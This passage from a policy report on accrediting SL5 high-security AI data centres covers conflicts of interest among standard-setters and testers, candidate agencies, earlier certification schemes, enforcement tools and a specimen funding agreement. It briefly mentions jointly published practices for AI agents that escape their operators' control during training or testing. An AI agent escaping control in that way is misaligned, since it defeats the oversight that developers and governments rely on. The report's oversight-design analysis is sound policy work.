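4. overseeing the testers, including who may do the work and whether different teams reach the same result.

Each combination of roles creates a different conflict of interest. A body that writes the requirements and also tests sites may leave out attacks it doesn't know how to carry out. A consultant who designed a company's defences won't be eager to find holes in them. A government that paid for a building would embarrass itself by refusing to accredit it.

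Combining jobs also has advantages. Testers are the first to learn that a requirement is useless, and they can fix it faster if they also write the standard. Few people understand both AI clusters and state attackers, and four separate organisations would compete to hire them. For a handful of SL5 sites, it is probably enough that whoever accredits a site didn't build it, fund it or test it, and doesn't profit from the result.

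### How the SL5 draft assigns the jobs

The SL5 draft has six named authors, who worked with two groups convened by the SL5 Task Force. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an executive group of decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government set the direction. A technical group developed and criticised the controls in five teams covering machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff.

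The draft's acknowledgements, still unfinished, list 19 contributors by name. Four work at Anthropic, one is OpenAI's security chief, and two work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. The list also includes Rob Joyce, who formerly led cybersecurity at the NSA. None of the 19 is identified as a serving government official. Being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

This group is well suited to finding out what a developer can build without halting its research. It is less suited to deciding how strict the rules should be, because several members would have to obey them or could sell services to those who do. Former officials also can't be expected to know what foreign intelligence services have learned to do since those officials left government.

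The accreditation rule is the weakest part of the draft. When a US intelligence agency builds a secure room under ICD 705, a government official accredits it. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the site, and company-issued clearances replace government ones. The company also chooses the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, and sets any value the draft leaves open, such as the cap on outbound bandwidth. The company can therefore set key requirements and judge its own compliance, and a security chief who refuses to sign delays the employer's most valuable model.

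No outside body is currently responsible for accrediting a private AI site to SL5, and someone has to approve the walls before the servers arrive, so an internal signature is a reasonable first step. But a government shouldn't release a grant based on that signature alone. It could also require a second decision by someone the company doesn't employ.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to classified threats | Independence | Public accountability |
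|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-backed non-profit | Strong on AI systems and data centres | None of its own | Relies on the companies it would judge | Publishes drafts and invites comments, but answers to no elected body |
| CAISI | Strong on testing models; little record of testing sites | Limited | No commercial stake, but exposed to political pressure | Answers to Congress; has stopped publishing its evaluations |
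| NSA | Strong on state attacks and cryptography | Best of the American candidates | Also wants to use the models | Mostly behind closed doors |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Strong on state attacks and on supervising private testers | Through its parent, the intelligence agency GCHQ | Shares that parent's interests | Publishes guidance, but its parent works in secret |
| Private auditors | Varies widely | Only through cleared staff | Usually paid by the company they audit | Mainly through contracts and professional rules |

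The NSA is already interested in the models. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Kosiba, an NSA official, described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. An agency that hopes to use a developer's best model may hesitate to fail that developer's data centre, or may threaten to fail it to get access to the model.

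Publication by a civilian agency doesn't guarantee that people will trust a standard. The NSA's expertise and NIST's public process together produced Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that few people trusted. NIST published it in 2006 after the NSA had championed it. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, NIST advised against using the generator, and it later withdrew the standard.

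A British arrangement is more encouraging. From 2010 a centre in Banbury examined equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for use in British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC supervised the work, and an accounting firm checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. In 2018 the board reported publicly that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. This shows that a body linked to an intelligence agency can publish unfavourable findings about a company that pays for the testing. It may have helped that the company was foreign and that the government never had to accredit a project of its own.

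### The dispute over CAISI and the NSA

In 2026 American officials and companies argued over who should evaluate what frontier models can do. A body that can measure a model's hacking skills may not be good at inspecting a data centre. But whichever body gets the staff, the classified computers and the developers' confidence would be the obvious choice to assess sites as well.

President Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

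Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The Director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST, CAISI's parent, but the three lead agencies only have to consult it.

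The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises having the NSA Director both help set the standard and make the final determination. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that an intelligence agency would do this work in secret, reducing public trust in the United States and abroad. Both objections would be stronger for accreditation tied to public money, because a developer can ignore a voluntary benchmark much more easily than a lost grant.

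OpenAI published its own plan in the same week. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI prefers civilian scientists at CAISI to the NSA. OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* calls for CAISI to have permanent legal authority and funding, freer hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and could help certify outside evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, relays a summary in which evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release.

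OpenAI's division of labour could work for security, although the company has an obvious interest in an evaluator without a veto. CAISI could publish the requirements and supervise testers, while a different official decides whether a site qualifies for support.

Money and staff are a bigger obstacle. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If a ten-person red team spends eight months testing a site and each member costs $300,000 a year, one test costs $2 million, and five a year would use up CAISI's whole budget. Rosen and Covino recommend at least $84 million a year, which would pay for a security division alongside the existing work on models.

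CAISI's independence has weakened too. The Associated Press reported that its director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been filling in. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but asks the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together and to publish CAISI's research where possible.

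By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. This worry is serious for a programme that the White House promotes, because those checking the sites would work for officials who want the sites to pass.

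The two bodies can work together. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA's renamed Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. The practices include using independent external auditors (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). But writing voluntary advice together is much easier than agreeing on whether a particular company has failed to meet the standard.

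### What NSPM-11 asks for

President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June comes closer to a standard for sites. Section 5(e) gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA Director 120 days, until about 3 October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, accompanied by guidance on baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies. Four White House officials review the strategy before publication.

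Section 5(f) set the same deadline for standard methods of testing and evaluating AI for national security. The White House included methods for "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems", which means checking that a system meets its requirements and keeping it compliant as it changes. Two White House officials review these methods before any publication, and parts may stay classified.

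Neither result seems to have been published by early December. The agencies may still have met both deadlines, since the memorandum only required them to finish or submit the work by October. The practices of 16 October are separate from the missing guidance. They deal with runaway agents, and NIST presented them as progress on the 2025 AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

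Even a published baseline wouldn't automatically cover Anthropic's or OpenAI's own data centres, because section 5(e) is about the national security agencies. The baseline could still apply to developers through contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements.

The White House's companion memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also favours the intelligence side. It has the Committee on National Security Systems set baseline cybersecurity requirements. The NSA Director has a seat on the committee, filled by a deputy, while the Secretary of Commerce may only recommend an adviser. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map later versions of the SL5 draft to one of the committee's existing documents. The NSA could therefore have considerable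 influence over the standard even if no one formally chooses it as the author.

### The record of earlier schemes

Governments have been checking other people's computer security since the 1980s, and have divided the jobs differently each time.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who makes the formal decision | Who pays for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | NSA | NSA | Government |
| Common Criteria | Private laboratory | National certification body | Vendor |
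| FedRAMP | Usually a private assessor | Government | Cloud provider |
| CMMC level 2, outside assessment | Private assessor | The same assessor | Contractor |
| CMMC level 3 | Defense Department | Defense Department | Government |

#### The Orange Book

The Orange Book was the Pentagon's 1983 standard for trustworthy computers. It graded products from D up to A1, which required a formally verified design. A centre at the NSA wrote the criteria, evaluated the products and awarded the grades.

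Only a handful of products reached A1. The computer maker DEC spent years developing a product to meet that grade, then cancelled it in 1990, just before it was due to go on sale, partly because too few customers wanted it. Even middle grades took a long time to get. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 but didn't receive its C2 rating, several steps below A1, until late 1999, weeks before it finished the next version of Windows.

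The NSA had plenty of expertise, but its evaluations were slow because deep examination takes time and commercial products kept changing. A three-year evaluation would take up most of an AI accelerator's working life.

#### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard from the late 1990s, replaced the Orange Book. Vendors pay private laboratories to test their products, and a national body certifies the results. In the United States the NSA runs that body, which shows that an intelligence agency can oversee testers without doing all the tests itself.

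The new system produced far more certificates, but they were easy to misread. Windows 2000 earned the fourth of seven assurance levels in October 2002. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through computers running it by exploiting a flaw in a network service. The certificate was legitimate, but it described how thoroughly a laboratory had examined a particular configuration, under assumptions that excluded a determined attacker on a hostile network. An SL5 certificate should therefore state which attacks the testers tried and on which configuration.

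#### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, approves cloud services for US government use. A private company normally tests the service, and the government decides whether to authorise it. Agencies can then reuse the result.

By the end of 2024, after roughly 13 years, FedRAMP had authorised about 350 services. GAO found in 2024 that estimates of the cost of authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP authorised more than twice as many services as the year before, partly by cutting its backlog and automating checks. Similar automation would speed up only the routine part of an SL5 assessment.

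#### From self-assessment to CMMC

Defence contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, and generally vouched for their own compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors weren't consistently applying the rules, including basic ones such as using strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. This is direct evidence against the accreditation rule in the SL5 draft, although a frontier developer has more to lose from a theft than a small parts supplier.

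The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In the rule, it estimated that about 76,600 organisations would need an outside assessment at level 2 and about 1,500 would need level 3. Contractors still assess themselves at level 1 and, in a few cases, at level 2. The first phase began in November 2025. The department scheduled the wider use of outside assessors for 10 November 2026, nearly seven years after it published the first version of the scheme.

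An outside assessment is valid for three years, so 76,600 organisations need about 25,500 assessments a year. If there were 100 assessment firms, each would have to complete about one every working day. SL5 wouldn't have this problem, since there may be only ten SL5 sites in the world, but there is a shortage of people who can imitate a top-priority state operation.

The Pentagon's own assessors check contractors at level 3, after a private assessor has confirmed that they meet level 2. A similar sequence would suit SL5. Private firms would check the ordinary controls, which are numerous and well understood, and government teams would then spend their limited time on attacks that only a state can imitate.

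### Private auditors and who accredits them

Rosen and Covino propose a federal scheme to accredit independent auditors of frontier developers, with rules on the access auditors get. A government could require an accredited audit before it buys from a company, or companies could get one voluntarily to show customers their quality. The proposal covers frontier developers in general, so auditors of SL5 sites would need additional skills in hardware, buildings and staff vetting.

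An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injury and property damage. This would have given them a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators later amended the bill, so certification may not bring this protection.

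The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit that state law requires. The agency would publish information about the auditors and give people a way to report misconduct. Enrolment makes bad auditors easier to trace, but it doesn't show that an auditor can break into an accelerator. For SL5, an accreditor could assess testing teams by planting known flaws in a practice site and counting how many each team finds.

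Government bodies already rely on private partners for some of this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI to measure dangerous assistance from models. Meta, which trains frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake doesn't mean the questions are biased, but an SL5 assessor should have to disclose such ties and shouldn't assess its owner's rivals.

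### Who pays, and what auditors may see

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a remedy on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

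The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment alone would help. Smoke is also easier to measure than resistance to a foreign intelligence service. But the remedy is inexpensive. Developers could pay into a fund, for instance through the levy discussed earlier, and the overseer could assign the testers and have another team repeat part of the work. With few qualified teams, the assignment would be more like rotation than random selection.

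Site auditors have to see network plans, firmware source code, staff-vetting procedures, maintenance logs and the results of earlier attacks, though not necessarily the weights. Together, these materials would be very useful to a thief. Auditors should therefore read the most sensitive material on site, leave their detailed findings there, and send only a summary to the accreditor's ordinary office.

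Under the SL5 draft, an employee would escort an outside auditor and log everything unless the company gave the auditor its highest clearance. Escorts protect the weights, but they also let the company see what the auditor is about to inspect. A government could solve this by having a separate body vet auditors and by requiring in the funding agreement that cleared auditors be allowed to choose what to inspect without notice. Two auditors could watch each other, which would preserve the two-person rule.

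### Challenging a secret requirement

Some requirements will depend on classified knowledge. The SL5 draft calls for 100-decibel shielding for racks but leaves open whether that much is necessary. Suppose the NSA insists on it and a developer thinks 60 decibels would do. The difference is a factor of 10,000 in power, so the construction needed could differ considerably. If the NSA's reason is a secret listening technique, the developer can't argue about whether the technique works at the relevant distance.

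Neither the June executive order nor NSPM-11 gives a company any right that it could enforce in court. A co-investment programme would need to write its own procedure into the funding agreement or a statute:

- The public standard states the result that the company has to achieve, and only the reason for it stays secret.
- A small panel of cleared engineers from outside the agency reviews the reason and can recommend a weaker or cheaper requirement.
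- The agency has to answer within a fixed time, so that a dispute can't hold up construction indefinitely.
- Every secret requirement expires after two or three years unless the agency justifies it again.

The panel wouldn't satisfy everyone, since its members would need clearances from the government whose judgement they are reviewing. It would still catch honest mistakes, and agencies tend to explain their decisions more carefully when a competent outsider will read the explanation.

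Secret tests are much easier to justify than secret requirements. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that keeping the company's chemistry questions private stops models from learning the answers in advance. Similarly, a developer can know exactly what its site has to withstand without knowing which attacks the red team will try.

### Whether allies could accept each other's findings

An allied government might want to run a copy of an American model in its own secure site, or to rely on American accreditation of a site it uses remotely. Repeating the whole assessment would be expensive and would show more people where the weaknesses are.

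The Common Criteria are the best precedent, though allies have been most willing to trust each other's certificates where the least was at stake. Five countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed in 1998 to recognise one another's certificates, and more than 30 countries now take part. The agreement originally covered the lower four of the seven assurance levels. Since 2014 it has generally covered only the lowest two, unless the members have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries recognises certificates at higher levels for a few products, such as smart cards.

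Recognising individual components is more realistic. The SL5 draft requires network encryptors to be validated to FIPS 140-3, an American cryptographic standard. The United States and Canada already run that validation programme together, using private laboratories. They could validate secure accelerators and bandwidth limiters in a similar way, because a laboratory can test a device without learning where it will be installed.

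A foreign government would find it harder to accept a certificate for a whole site, because it would also have to trust the host's staff vetting, guards and secret threat intelligence. Rosen and Covino want CAISI and the British AI Security Institute to share more information, evaluate models jointly and exchange staff. If the two also assessed a few sites together, each could see how strict the other is before accepting its certificates on trust. But the host would have to let foreign testers look for flaws in one of its most sensitive buildings, and a government that keeps software flaws secret for its own spies may not want to show an ally which ones it would use.

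## Who can enforce the standard, and on what terms

Accreditation has little force unless a company loses something when its site fails. A developer that builds an SL5 site entirely with its own money has very few obligations to the state, but public support comes with conditions. The table shows what American officials could do if a developer broke those conditions.

| Action | Who could take it | Basis |
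|---|---|---|
| Withhold payment | The agency that awarded the money | Grant or contract terms |
| Recover money | The same agency, or the Justice Department if the company lied | Repayment terms; False Claims Act |
| Restrict use of a facility | Its owner, or a funder with a contractual right | Ownership; the funding agreement |
| End or bar government business | Heads of agencies | NSPM-11; supply-chain law |
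| Cut off foreign users of a model | Commerce Department | Export controls |
| Require a model to move into an SL5 enclave | Nobody, clearly | A new agreement or statute |

Officials have strong tools for taking money away from a company, but hardly any for making it guard a model better.

### Grant terms

Federal grant rules already let an agency withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs or end an award when the recipient breaks its terms. Withholding money is much easier than recovering it. Once a company has spent a grant on concrete and shielding, the agency may have to sue to get the money back, and a company in financial trouble may be unable to repay it.

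The government can also give up its right to recover grant money. When the government agreed to take a stake in Intel in August 2025, the company announced that the repayment terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants would end, so that it could treat the money as permanent capital.

### False claims about security

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth.

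LOGZONE, an Alabama defence contractor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations about its cybersecurity on two Navy contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The company had given itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Government assessors later scored it at −170, on a scale from −203 to 110. No court found LOGZONE liable.

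Settlements in larger cases have also been modest. Honeywell settled for $2 million (Shumaker, *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*), and the contractor MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million (Defense and Munitions, *$4.6M warning shot*, 2026). Anthropic took in $507,144 in revenue about every eight minutes in the first half of 2026. But liability grows with the award, so a developer that obtained a $500 million grant through false statements could owe $1.5 billion.

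This law suits SL5 better than ordinary liability does because it doesn't require proof of a theft. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* explains that a false certification can create liability even if no attack occurs, and that whistleblowers increasingly drive these cases. A successful whistleblower normally receives 15% to 30% of the recovery, which on $1.5 billion would be at least $225 million. An engineer who knows the bandwidth cap has been off for months would have a strong financial incentive to report it.

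The law would also strengthen self-accreditation, the weakest part of the SL5 draft. If a company's security chief had to sign a certificate with every payment request, a reckless signature could be expensive. The certificate would have to state checkable facts, such as that the cap stood at 10 kilobytes a second on 1 March, because a claim that a site "could plausibly thwart" a leading state would be hard to prove false.

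The Act also normally applies only where the government pays or loses money, so it would do little to enforce a bargain that offers faster permits instead of cash. Enforcement is slow too. LOGZONE settled more than four and a half years after it submitted its score, and a frontier developer would replace its best model several times in that period.

### Procurement rules and exclusion

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 could turn security requirements into conditions of sale. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describes a risk-based framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the Pentagon buys. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says it covers subjects including supply chains, workforce risks, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must also consider the risk that the rules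 slow progress.

Section 1533 of the same act requires a separate framework for assessing AI models, including their security requirements, by June 2027. Both frameworks could give the Pentagon concrete requirements to enforce. But the Pentagon's rules would mainly cover what it buys, and the model that most needs SL5 may be one that a developer uses only for its own research.

The threat in section 3(b) of NSPM-11 is broader. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2, including any work those companies do as subcontractors. If an agency ends a contract for convenience, it normally pays for work already done, but after a termination for default the company may owe the extra cost of a replacement.

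Section 2 calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures", so an agency could arguably apply section 3(b) to a developer that kept failing security tests. But most of section 2 covers the government's access to and control over AI, and Breaking Defense read section 3(b) as aimed at companies that try to restrict how the government uses their products.

The Pentagon has already used an even stronger power against Anthropic, after the dispute over limits on weapons and surveillance. It excluded the company under FASCSA, a 2018 supply-chain law that lets agencies bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court didn't require malicious intent and found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model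 and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but the judges treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The matter isn't settled. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a California judge had called a parallel designation under another law "unlawful retaliation" in August. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

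If the ruling stands, it will be harder to persuade companies to accept co-investment. An agency could probably exclude a developer for dangerous security weaknesses, but it could also exclude one with strong security after a dispute over terms of use. A company considering letting the same government inspect its site has reason to worry about how officials would use what they find.

### Export controls

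The Commerce Department can act much faster than a court. It lifted its June order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models after 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic had by then agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). A similar order could therefore halt much of the research on an unreleased model. Officials might offer to lift it once the developer moved the model into an accredited enclave, which would give officials some of the power missing from the last row of the table.

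The order would be a crude way to enforce the standard, because it restricts who uses a model and doesn't make the weights harder to steal. It also came with little explanation. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. A programme that depended on such orders would give a company no fixed standard to meet.

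### European and Illinois law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue is double its first-half figure, its maximum fine would be about $1 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

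"Adequate" doesn't mean SL5. The Act is also designed for models that companies put on the market, and its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A model used only for research inside an air-gapped enclave might therefore fall outside the duty.

Illinois has chosen to legislate on audits. A duty to be audited is easier to enforce than a duty to be secure, because an official can check whether the audit took place. But a state government can't give auditors the classified knowledge or the attack teams needed to test an SL5 site. State AI laws also face federal opposition. WilmerHale reports that a December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge those the administration considers burdensome.

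### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
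4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This is a sensible structure, and an SL5 agreement could reuse it. But the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, and the companies will meet to develop standards. Basu (2026) summed up the last of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

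The accord also deals mainly with what models might do to other people's systems, so a company could honour it fully and still be an easy target for weight theft. It provides no payment that an official could withhold from a company that ignores it. A company that publicly claimed to comply and didn't could conceivably face a case for deceiving customers or investors, but that is much less certain than a contract penalty.

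### Switching the highest tier on

A developer could meet every building requirement and still keep its best model on ordinary servers. The SL5 Task Force and its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, have given different targets for how quickly a developer should be able to switch. The target is six months in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, three to six months elsewhere in the Task Force's material, and one to three months in *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff biography from the institute.

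The difference is important because someone has to make the decision before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose that a relevant ability, such as the length of research task a model can complete alone, doubles every four months. If activation takes T months, the trigger has to be set at 2^(−T/4) of the dangerous level:

- With six months' notice, the trigger is about 35% of the dangerous level.
- With three months' notice, it is about 59%.
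- With one month's notice, it is about 84%.

At 35%, a company might accept years of restrictions for a model that, because progress slows, never becomes dangerous. Faster activation would reduce such false alarms, so rehearsals and easier migration could be well worth funding.

In the draft, the company makes the decision and chooses the capability threshold. Nevo describes SL5 as an option for both government and industry "if it becomes strategically important", but doesn't say which of them would decide to use it. The June executive order on AI lets the NSA Director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Director's decision is based on a model's hacking ability, but the draft's main concern is a model that can automate AI research.

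A funding agreement could set a threshold for each ability. An evaluator that the company doesn't control would measure both at fixed points during training, since a company could otherwise avoid crossing a threshold by not running the test. Either the company or the government could ask for earlier activation if it learned of a serious threat.

The agreement also has to cover what happens if the company refuses to work under the restrictions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the government has contributed $0.7 billion and that complying would cost the company $2 billion in sales. If the only penalty is repaying the $0.7 billion, the company comes out $1.3 billion ahead by refusing. A penalty of more than $2 billion would remove that incentive, but few companies would risk it for a $0.7 billion grant.

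The government could pay for the promise in advance. If both sides put the chance of activation at one in ten, the promise costs the company an expected $0.2 billion (0.1 × $2 billion). A total contribution of about $0.9 billion would buy the site and a commitment, backed by the larger penalty, to use it.

This works only while the cost of switching is predictable. A developer that believes it is months away from automating its own research may expect to gain far more than $2 billion by staying outside the enclave, in which case it would pay. American courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering a company to perform it. For that situation, Congress would have to give a named official the power to order a model moved or stopped, subject to a quick appeal to a court.

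### Funder, customer and judge

The state would fund the site, judge its security and use the developer's models, and activation would bring those roles into conflict. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the government depends on. Moving a model into an air-gapped enclave could cut off the government's use of it, unless the agencies had their own copy or a connection inside. The agency that paid for the enclave might demand activation while another agency objected to losing its best tool.

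The government also finds it hard to stop using a supplier it has punished. Breaking Defense reports that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA was using. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the government kept using the company's ClaudeGov product after calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Even so, Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has confirmed the figure.

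A threat to drop a supplier is more credible when the government has others. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 helps because it requires agencies to quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. Small automatic penalties are more credible than exclusion because no official has to choose between enforcing the rules and keeping a useful model.

The White House has already written a reasonable procedure for agencies that need an exception. A waiver under section 3(b) lasts at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two senior presidential advisers within 30 days. An SL5 agreement could use the same terms and require the agency head to send the report to the accreditor as well.

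### A specimen agreement

In an illustrative agreement, a developer builds a $1 billion enclave at its own site, and the government contributes up to $700 million in five payments.

| Stage | What the developer has to show | Payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An accepted design and a baseline attack on its existing servers | $70 million | $70 million |
| Construction | Shielding that passes inspection before the servers arrive | $140 million | $210 million |
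| First test | A completed attack exercise, with urgent flaws repaired | $210 million | $420 million |
| First year | Quarterly exercises and a major software update, with repairs on time | $210 million | $630 million |
| Rehearsal | A model moved into the enclave and working there, and published results | $70 million | $700 million |

**Staged payments.** Some critics fear that a grant would pay for security the company had already planned, so the developer discloses its existing security budget before the design stage, and the government shares only the spending above it. Holding back 70% of the money until after construction also protects taxpayers if the site doesn't work, but the developer has to finance the gap. If it has spent $500 million by the end of construction and received $210 million, borrowing the other $290 million at 10% costs $29 million a year. A large company could easily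 afford this, but a start-up might not find a lender, so the government may have to pay smaller developers earlier.

For independent tests, the overseer assigns the testers and pays them from a common fund. The developer gets its money for completing the exercise and repairing what the testers found, even if they stole a dummy copy of the weights. If only a clean result earned $210 million, the company would have a strong incentive to argue for weak testers and short tests. The tests also answer the complaint that certification rewards paperwork. However, outsiders learn where the site is vulnerable, and some companies will refuse for that reason alone.

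The developer has two weeks to fix an urgent flaw and four weeks to fix a serious one. After that it loses $2 million a day from its next payment, so a $210 million payment would be gone in 105 days. Faults in accelerators may take a whole chip generation to fix, so the accreditor can approve a temporary defence instead. Moving the weights out of a failing site could make matters worse if they have nowhere safer to go, so the agreement lets the accreditor close the outbound link and stop new models from entering. A developer that relies on the enclave for daily research would fear this term most, and might keep its most important work elsewhere to avoid it.

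**Recovery of funds.** The developer repays everything if it lies about its controls or secretly disables them. If it abandons the site, it repays an amount that falls by a fifth each year, so leaving after three years costs $280 million. It repays nothing if it followed the agreement and the technology still failed, because the public agreed to share that risk. Investors may treat a possible repayment as debt. Intel's case suggests that companies will press to have the repayment term removed later, and Congress could make removal harder by requiring public notice before any change.

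**Access for other developers.** To limit the advantage that public money gives the leading companies, the government receives the right to share the enclave's design. It publishes the general architecture and gives the sensitive details only to developers whose staff have passed vetting. Sharing reduces the funded company's head start, and each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. A company with an unusually good design might prefer to build without public money, so the government could exempt technology the company had already developed at its own expense.

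Once the developer has fixed the flaws, the accreditor publishes what each exercise was allowed to try, the working days it took, the time to repair each class of flaw and the public money spent. Secrecy is already a problem. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. In November, Trump ordered federal contractors to withhold communications from Congress when the White House or an agency considers them privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. A statute requiring the results to go straight to the relevant congressional committees would therefore be safer than a promise in the contract. Listed companies will worry about their share price and about lawsuits that quote the report.

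Under the agreement, the government may penalise the developer only for security failures. It may not use entry rules, clearances or test results to win a dispute over the government's use of the model. An official outside the funding and customer agencies decides whether the developer has broken the terms, and the developer can appeal. These limits directly address fears of agency control and should persuade more companies to sign. However, agencies could refuse to take part because they would lose bargaining power. A contract also can't cancel statutory powers such as those under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), so Congress would have to write the main limits into law.
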